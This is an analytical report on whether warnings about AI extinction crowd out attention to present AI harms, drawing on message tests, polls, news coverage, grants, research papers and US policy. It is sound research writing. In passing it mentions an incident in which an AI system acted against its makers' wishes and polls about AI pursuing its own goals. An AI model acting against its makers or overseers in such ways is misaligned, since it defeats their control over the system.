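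Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so that share had little room to rise. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Some of this increase may be politeness towards a speaker people had chosen to hear, although the survey was anonymous. The event suggests that a long explanation can persuade interested newcomers, which a one-line message in an online survey may not. But the survey had no question about support for a particular law.

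### What the tests can be compared on

| Test | Participants | What the warning was compared with | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | A control group | Perceived risk, support for an agency and a pause |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Five other themes | Which messages people found compelling |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 Britons | Other AI harms | Willingness to act |
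| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | An earlier script | Reactions to a script, views on six policies |
| Harvard event | 89 attendees | Their own earlier answers | Perceived risk, confidence, priority |

The dissertation and the British trial could both be right, even though they seem to disagree. A warning about catastrophe may increase support for regulation while a warning about a harm closer to people's daily lives gets more people to act. An organisation that can afford only one advertising campaign should care mostly about which warning gets people to act, while a scientist deciding whether to speak honestly to a journalist should care more about the effect on support for regulation.

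Nearly everyone who ran these tests had a stake in them. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the survey that measured his success. Lightspeed Grants helped fund the dissertation. Social Change Lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, so the win for environmental harms deserves a little suspicion. Random assignment limits how much such interests can affect a result, but researchers still choose which harms to test and how to describe them.

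The likely bias of Trippenbach and colleagues is harder to guess. They take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction messages fail. But they argue at length that such messages don't work before presenting their survey as "experimental validation". They also wrote the messages for both the theme they expected to lose and the ones they expected to win. The test would be fairer if people who believe in each theme wrote its messages.

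### Which risk to mention first

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. They hope this will make AI a more important political issue and create demand for "structural measures" that also reduce the most severe risks. The script Engagious recommends also starts with everyday problems, but then moves on to catastrophe.

Some of the people most worried about extinction reject softer messages. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Later that year, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused others in AI safety of hiding their beliefs. They said people who privately wanted development to stop were publicly asking for whatever seemed feasible, which misled the public and made stronger measures look extreme. Soares argued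 in 2025 that people working on AI policy should state their fears openly, and that listeners take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

These replies contain a claim about honesty and a claim about policy, which is that modest warnings win modest laws. The dissertation gives the policy claim some support, because fear increased support for a pause more than for an ordinary regulator. Engagious's tests also support it. People backed the six proposals tested without worrying about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants incident reports and federal tests doesn't need to mention extinction. But none of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence. A campaigner who wants a law that would stop it has to explain why it should be stopped, and lost jobs are a reason for a different law, such as one that pays for retraining.

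Trippenbach and colleagues assume that concern about jobs will turn into support for rules on the most dangerous systems. No one running these tests checked whether it does. Researchers could find out by showing people messages about jobs, children or extinction and then asking whether they support particular bills, including one that pays displaced workers and one that limits the training of frontier models.

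The claim about honesty applies more to some softer messages than to others. A speaker who starts with a harm the audience already understands is teaching well, and deceives nobody if they go on to say what worries them most. A group that fears extinction but campaigns only on child safety is harder to defend. It may sincerely care about children, but its supporters might feel used if they learned the campaign's main purpose, and opponents would have a reason to tell them. None of the tests measured how people react when they find out.

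The Hugging Face story makes it easier for a speaker to be both vivid and candid, because it is a concrete event in which an AI system did something its makers did not want. It doesn't show that AI could cause extinction, and a speaker who implied that it did would mislead people by overstating the evidence.

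## What opinion surveys show about concern and priority

A message test can show which warning persuades people, but legislators also want to know what voters already think. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes the data scientist David Shor as saying that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about half a percent mention AI or advances in computer technology. The two figures are compatible because Shor's is close to a measure of concern, while Gallup's measures salience. A politician who saw only one of them would misjudge the voters.

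### How wording changes the answer

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and within weeks several pollsters asked the public about the danger. Quinnipiac University reported its poll in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos.

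| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Shor, date not given | Likelihood that AI could threaten humanity's survival | Very or somewhat likely | 64% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
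| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |

The polls' results are more similar than their headline figures suggest. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only somewhat concerned, and Politico's 63% includes 26% who called the risk moderate. Excluding them leaves 38% and 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll who called the risk high. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and about as many express milder concern.

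Survey respondents readily say that something is likely to wipe out humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion.

Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans stricter questions that month. Only 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The answer scales and samples differed from YouGov's, so the time limits may not explain the whole gap. But in another 2023 poll, for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed with the extinction statement. It is easy to agree that something should be a global priority when respondents don't have to rank it against other priorities.

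Rethink Priorities also pointed out that "concerned" can mean that people think a disaster is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. It therefore asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% said little or not at all.

Wording also affects answers to policy questions. In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI research. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after telling people that some technology leaders had signed the pause letter and others disagreed with it. In September 2026, 48% told Politico that AI development should pause and 31% that it should continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to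 slow AI down but not stop it. Politico's 48% therefore probably includes people who would have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

### Change since 2023

Polls that repeat a question in the same wording give the best evidence of change. On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again on 20 November, the share was 43%. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement both came between the two polls. They produced no lasting rise in this measure, though it might have fallen further without them.

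MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey with nearly the same wording, in which the figure was 36%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows the same split on a broader question. The table gives the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

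| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The overall figure has barely changed since 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Pew conducted its poll in June 2026, so the September warnings could not have caused this. People may be following their party's politicians, since President Trump favours fast AI development. By October the parties also differed over extinction, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans calling the risk high in the ABC poll. If this continues, extinction warnings may become associated with one party, which would make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both.

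Like other before-and-after comparisons, these trends can't show what effect the warnings had. In September 2026, for example, the warnings coincided with news about AI agents hacking companies and with a midterm campaign in which candidates argued about data centres.

The short-term changes were small. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, that rise could easily be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March.

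Comparing people who had heard the news with people who hadn't would not solve the problem. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. The rest probably follow the news less in general, and may differ in many other ways.

### Extinction beside other AI harms

More people worry about AI's other harms than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would be lost, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. Extinction had the lowest share of these, at 33%. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

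Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears had a similar result in spring 2026. AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, and the fear that it will harm the economy ranked seventh.

This fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. After more than three years of extinction warnings, the public has not forgotten AI's other harms. But not all of these are present harms. Many people who fear mass unemployment are worried about the future, as are those who fear extinction.

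A pollster could test the critics' complaint more directly by asking whether extinction gets too much attention compared with AI's other dangers. Quinnipiac asked a fairly similar question about which worried people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% said autonomous AI agents. But someone who worries more about misuse might still want to hear more about rogue AI. The question also doesn't isolate the present harms that concern the critics. Its human misuse category would include a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which critics are unlikely to call a present harm.

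### What people rank first

Gallup asks people to name the most important problem in their own words. In its poll of 4–19 November 2026, just after the midterm elections, about 20% named the cost of living or inflation and 16% the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. Half a percent name AI or computers, and some of them may be thinking of a data centre near their home rather than extinction. In a poll of 1,000 people, half a percent is five people, so even a doubling after the September warnings could be due to chance.

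The question also records only people's top concern, so it misses concerns they rank lower. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% in August 2026. Governments still work hard to prevent terrorism, because they built agencies and passed laws to do so when voters were paying attention. AI has not had a similar period of public attention, so low salience is a bigger obstacle to passing new AI laws than to keeping existing counter-terrorism laws.

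Other ways of measuring priority give higher numbers. An October Gallup poll asked voters how important various issues were to their vote (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy and healthcare led, with 50% calling each extremely important, and climate change came last of 11 issues at 29% (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). Because voters could call several issues extremely important, even the last-place issue scored far higher than AI does on Gallup's open question.

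Believing in a catastrophe doesn't necessarily change how people vote. A comment under the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* draws a comparison with climate change, where more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties saw no huge surge in support.

Pollsters at The Argument worry that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority for voters. One of them pointed out that polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. Job losses could also make AI more important to voters without a crisis. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

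### What researchers and local officials expect

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports how 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging if they happened. Voters rated the risks as a whole more likely and more damaging than experts did, and a larger share of them wanted slower AI development.

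The paper cites *Nature*'s editorial and concludes that policy should balance all classes of risk. The ratings don't quite establish that, because nobody had to choose between the risks. The experts may also be unrepresentative. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences, offering a $50 gift card, and only 120 agreed to take part. People with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

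A much larger survey of AI researchers also found that they worry about both kinds of harm. According to the summary in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The risks that highly concerned them included misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control.

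Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought it would make war between great powers more likely. The researchers asked about 17 effects of AI but not about extinction, so the results can't show how officials would have ranked it.

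Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, but their expectations of what AI would do did not change significantly. They may have started to see AI as something governments had to deal with now, without thinking it more dangerous than before. ChatGPT's release is one possible reason. The warnings may also have contributed, since the extinction statement came out in the middle of the second survey.

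The officials mostly supported policies on familiar problems. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation had 76%, and rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72%. A smaller majority, 52%, supported bias audits of AI used in employment decisions. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives the people who advise them considerable influence.

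### Permission without much pressure

Most Americans would accept stricter rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. Legislators are therefore unlikely to lose many votes by supporting safety standards.

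But a legislator who does nothing also has little to fear, as long as few people vote on the issue. Low salience also helps organised groups, because companies and campaigners follow the details of bills that most voters never hear about. Within days of Quinnipiac's poll, Trump was praising an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, although most people supported independent standards.

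This support is linked to trust as well as to fear of AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, using a national survey from 2023, that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to slow or ban its development. So were people who trusted the government, while those who trusted AI companies were less willing. These correlations don't show that raising fear would raise support. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people can want those leaders regulated without believing what they say about extinction.

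It is also unclear what kind of standards the public supports. "Independent safety standards" could mean checking hiring software for bias or testing whether a frontier model can escape human control, and the 86% who support them did not say which they had in mind.

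## What news, search and funding records show

Newspapers could stop covering biased software, and foundations could stop funding work on it, even if people worried about it as much as ever. Surveys would miss that change, but records of coverage, searches and grants should show it. In late 2023, Erich Grunewald complained that people on both sides were making confident claims about distraction without looking at any evidence, and he made the first attempt to check those claims against such records.

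Grunewald, who worked in AI governance but wrote in a personal capacity, placed himself closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on present harms. He looked at searches, social media followers, grants and policy. On policy, he counted President Biden's executive order as evidence that existential risk was not distracting from present harms, and the UK's summit as weaker evidence that it was. He thought each kind of evidence was weak on its own, but concluded that together they gave some reason to think that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention or resources for present harms.

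### A causal model of Google searches

Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the general rise in interest in AI. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and a topic such as algorithmic bias. Holding general interest constant, he estimated how far the two still move together and treated that remaining link as the effect of interest in existential risk. He used Google data from January 2022 onwards and expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much a topic's search interest usually varies. An effect of 0.3 is fairly weak, like moving from the 50th to the 62nd percentile.

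He applied the model to 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the 95% interval included zero, so the data can't show whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in them. The table shows the other four. Its last column compares searches after the burst of extinction warnings with searches between ChatGPT's release and that burst.

| Search | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Change in searches |
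|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The two negative effects are for subjects, while the two positive ones are for Bender, a critic of the warnings, and for an organisation founded by another critic, Joy Buolamwini. Someone who reads that Bender dismisses talk of extinction may look her up without becoming interested in wage theft. The warnings may therefore have drawn attention to the dispute over extinction rather than to harms such as wage theft.

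Grunewald set the copyright result aside because "copyright" covers much more than AI. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the small negative effect on "AI ethics", which his summary leaves out. Searches for both subjects still rose a good deal. If the estimates are right, searches would have risen slightly more without the interest in existential risk, as we would expect if it drew some attention away from other issues while the field was growing quickly.

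There is good reason to doubt the estimates, though, because the model assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. Grunewald admits that this is unlikely to be true. For example, if authors sued an AI company in a month with little news about extinction, interest in one subject would seem to reduce interest in the other even if neither affected the other. He also checked the model on people who warn about AI, and it estimated that interest in existential risk raised searches for Yudkowsky by 0.1. That is a quarter of the effect it estimated for Bender, which is hard to believe because Yudkowsky is the person most identified with the subject.

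The period was also short. Searches for existential risk jumped in spring 2023 and then fell back. As Grunewald says, interest in other topics may have held up afterwards only because existential risk was no longer getting much attention.

His data on Twitter followers have similar limits. Critics focused on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the burst of warnings as before it. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after. All three were taking part in the public argument about extinction, so people may have started following them because of that argument.

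### Grants to critics of the warnings

Grunewald also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups. In three cases the same foundation funded the same group in both 2021 and 2023. The grants ran for different numbers of years, so the table shows the average amount per year for each.

| Recipient | Foundation | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
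|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| DAIR | Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three groups received more funding. Both Ford grants date from August 2023, after the extinction statement, but MacArthur may have made its grant before the warnings. The list also includes no renewal of a MacArthur grant that gave DAIR $500,000 a year from 2021. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

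These figures make it unlikely that funders abandoned the best-known critics in the first few months. Grunewald acknowledged that foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities. He also gave no comparable figures for extinction research or government spending, so his list can't show which kind of work grew faster. Later studies count news articles and research papers rather than money, so funding is the part of the distraction hypothesis with the least evidence on either side.

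Critics often object to the imbalance itself. Bristow and colleagues describe a belief among critics that people worried about extinction have been better organised and better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential positions. Some on the other side dispute this. Even a large imbalance would not prove displacement, because the money for extinction research might otherwise have gone to malaria prevention.

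### What newspapers covered

The broadest count of news coverage of AI suggests that extinction was never close to being the main topic. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the negative effects of AI in each one. Of the 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported such effects, 7.24% covered existential risks. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, and privacy in 13.6%.

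The model put about 15% of the 1,060 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand in a plainly wrong category. The researchers also couldn't read nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and dead links. These problems seem unlikely to hide a heavy press focus on extinction. However, some of the societal risks, such as future unemployment, are not present harms.

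Existential risk's 7% share of articles could still matter to people working on one particular harm. If all of those articles had covered discrimination instead, discrimination's share would have risen from 13% to at most about 20%. Direct replacement of one story by another therefore reduced discrimination's share by at most about 7 percentage points, and may not have reduced it at all.

Extinction had a larger share in Spain. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,705 articles that six Spanish news outlets published in the year after ChatGPT's release. It identified 547 passages that used the word "risk" and named what AI might damage. Risks to civilisation and humanity made up the largest share, at 27.7%, followed by risks to individuals, at 26.5%.

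Part of the difference from the global figure comes from the method. Journalists probably use "risk" more for disasters that might happen than for harms that have already happened, and an article about a wrongful arrest may never contain the word. The Spanish category also includes disinformation campaigns and espionage as well as extinction. The study covers only the year when the warnings were newest.

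Its monthly figures are closer to a test for distraction. Mentions of risks to civilisation rose from 25 in April 2023 to 31 in May and 42 in November, when the UK held its summit. But the outlets also published more about AI, with 234 articles in April, 316 in May and 411 in November. Each of those months had about ten mentions per hundred articles, so most of the rise in mentions came from the growth in AI coverage.

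Mentions of risks to individuals rose from nine in March to 24 in April, after the pause letter, then fell to 17 in May. The fall could reflect distraction, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance. The researchers link the May peak in mentions of risks to civilisation to the extinction statement, but that came out on 30 May, so it can't be the main cause. Hinton's departure from Google at the start of the month is a more likely cause.

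The Spanish study also counted who wrote the articles or was quoted in them, which bears on *Nature*'s complaint about a narrow group. Companies made up 21.5% of the voices and regulators 25.6%, compared with 3.8% for charities and campaign groups and 4.6% for ordinary people. The debate was therefore narrow, but without figures from before the warnings, it is unclear whether the warnings made it narrower.

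In Sweden, concern about both short-term and long-term AI risks grew, and concern about the short term grew more. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. They judged 31 to be mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones, and 32 about neither. No politician, campaign group or university computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One of the researchers had written a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague coded that one. The numbers are small, but Sweden is a demanding test of the critics' view because two of its best-known voices on AI, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, warn about where the technology is heading.

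Some warnings are too vague to classify as being about either existential risk or more immediate harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. A reader could take that phrase to mean extinction, fraud or both.

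In Allaham and colleagues' data, right-leaning outlets covered existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that right-leaning American outlets emphasized mass harm or extinction within one category of risk. Yet by 2026 Democrats worried more about extinction, so this earlier slant seems to have had little lasting effect on which party's voters worried more.

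### What researchers published

Research papers provide a longer record, which includes a possible sign of displacement. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. The table shows each field's number of papers and share of all accepted papers.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
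| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety research grew far faster than ethics research, but both grew. Their combined share of papers at the ten conferences rose from about 5% to about 12%, so safety gained its share from research in neither field. Papers focused on race stayed at 5–7% of ethics papers each year.

The exception is the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025 while the share of safety papers reached 6.4%. Ethics researchers still published 836 papers there that year, more than twice as many as at all ten conferences in 2020. But a smaller share may mean less influence over what the field considers important. Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, expected research on racial harm to stay out of the places where safety research was growing, and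 their figures support them on this point.

Those figures are much weaker evidence about extinction warnings, because most safety papers are about other topics. Nearly three-quarters deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or alignment training, all of which help companies sell well-behaved chatbots. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers concern scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, likewise found much safety work on practical problems with current systems. The count of 28 probably understates interest in existential risk, because some people study interpretability out of fear of extinction and much of the field's work never goes to a conference.

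Safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. The rise came just after both the extinction warnings and the release of ChatGPT, which gave thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study, so the timing doesn't settle the matter either.

### What separate networks imply

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one community, which seems to suggest that the two fields have little to do with each other. That would make it easier to believe that they compete. Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart authors were by linking any two who had written a paper together and counting the links between one author and another.

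The divide looks smaller when measured by the distances between authors than it does in the headline figure. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. That is a real gap, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five links, so ethics researchers were on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Within seven links, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

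The connections also depend on few people, as the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration reflects a general pattern in science, where a few prolific people link many others.

None of this measures competition for resources. Heart surgeons and cancer researchers seldom write papers together, yet both can benefit when a health budget grows, and even coauthors may compete for the same professorship. Separation does, however, affect how funders have to choose. If few applicants can study bias and loss of control in one project, a foundation with a single budget for responsible AI has to decide how much to give each camp, and a persuasive warning about extinction could influence that decision.

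The relative size of the AI safety and AI ethics fields depends on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability, and find about as many pure safety papers as pure ethics papers. Silva and Oduro use a narrower definition and find about half as many safety papers as ethics papers over the same six years. People can therefore choose a count that supports either the claim that safety is crowding out ethics or the claim that safety is still the smaller field.

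### The missing comparison

None of these records can show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings about existential risk. Grunewald found the same problem in environmental policy. Deaths from air pollution fell as a share of all deaths during decades of growing concern about climate change, but he pointed out that this could have happened even if that concern had distracted from air pollution.

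Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the warnings by comparing newspapers that covered the pause letter and the extinction statement heavily with newspapers that barely mentioned them. If coverage of bias and fraud had been following the same trend in both groups before March 2023, any gap that opened afterwards would be a reasonable estimate of the warnings' effect. If the warnings distract from present harms, coverage of those harms should fall in the first group relative to the second. A relative rise would mean that one kind of warning helps the other. Allaham and colleagues' collection might be suitable because it begins 14 months before the pause letter and includes African outlets, which covered existential risk less than those of any other region.

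The weakness of this design is that editors choose what to cover. A newspaper that ran many stories about extinction may have hired a new technology reporter, who would also write more about bias. A cleaner comparison would use differences in coverage that have nothing to do with AI, such as a warning getting less attention because it was published on the day of an earthquake. Researchers could compare how much newspapers wrote about present harms in the weeks after warnings published on busy and quiet news days, leaving out the first few days, when the other news would also displace stories about present harms. This requires many warnings, so it is more practical with the larger number in 2026 than with the few in 2023.

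The best evidence on whether funding for work on extinction displaces funding for other work would be in foundations' own files. Some foundations began to fund work on extinction at different times, and others never did. If those that began then rejected more proposals on hiring bias than before, while the others did not, that would be good evidence of displacement. Published grant lists can't show this because they leave out rejected applicants.

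## What laws and summits have covered since 2023

Published laws, vetoes and summit declarations show what governments did after the extinction warnings. If the warnings crowd out work on present harms, we would expect legislatures to have passed rules on catastrophic risk instead of rules on bias, fraud and labour. If concern about catastrophic risk and concern about present harms reinforce each other, legislatures would have passed both kinds of rule. If the warnings provoke a backlash, opponents would have used them to defeat both.

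The texts alone can't show which laws would have passed without existential-risk framing. It helps to know who argued for each law and what its opponents attacked.

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order opens with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but does not list extinction. Later sections, which deal with catastrophic risk, required companies to report the largest training runs and share safety test results, and set up screening for synthetic DNA that could help someone build a pathogen.

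The warnings plausibly influenced those later sections, which had little precedent in American policy. The parts on discrimination had an earlier precedent in the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which the White House published in October 2022. The order's text therefore added one set of concerns to another, but it did less for either than its length suggests, because most of it instructed federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI law archive AGORA, classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to private companies.

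President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one item in a much longer order (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) stated that the new policy aimed for American leadership and AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, whichever risk that work concerned (Federal Register, 2025).

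The people behind this backlash said little about extinction. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Government Technology reported that experts expected the new administration to do less about discrimination and more about cybersecurity and the workforce. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 matched those expectations. It told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, but it also called for officials to test frontier models for national security dangers, including help with biological weapons.

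The backlash against Biden's AI policy hit the parts that dealt with bias harder than the parts that dealt with catastrophe. Blaming the backlash on extinction warnings doesn't explain this difference. But the complaint that the policy hindered innovation applied to both parts, and the requirement to report large training runs also ended.

### What federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts the risks that appear in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including executive orders, agency documents, and bills that never passed. The table shows some of the 24 risks. The last column counts documents that set out measures against the risk in detail, usually in at least a paragraph.

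| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
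| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Rogue AI, the danger at the centre of most extinction warnings, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination and fewer than a quarter as many as fraud, so it can hardly have crowded either issue out of federal policy. Catastrophic misuse appears in slightly more documents than discrimination.

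The count supports one of the critics' complaints, that policymakers neglect labour. Only seven documents deal in detail with inequality and job quality. But rogue AI gets nearly as little attention, so it is unlikely to have displaced labour. If any topic did, it was more likely security. Hung and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that legislators find it hard to agree on these harms because they involve disputes over values and distribution.

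Hung and colleagues don't break the figures down by year, so they can't show whether discrimination received relatively less attention after spring 2023. A language model classified the documents, after a trial compared several models with human experts on six of them. The collection also leaves out general laws, such as the civil rights statutes that already forbid biased hiring, whether by a person or a computer.

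Congress has passed few of the bills in the collection. The best-known AI law it has passed, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, concerns a present harm. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them.

### California's vetoes and the state laws that followed

California came close to passing a law on catastrophic risk in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

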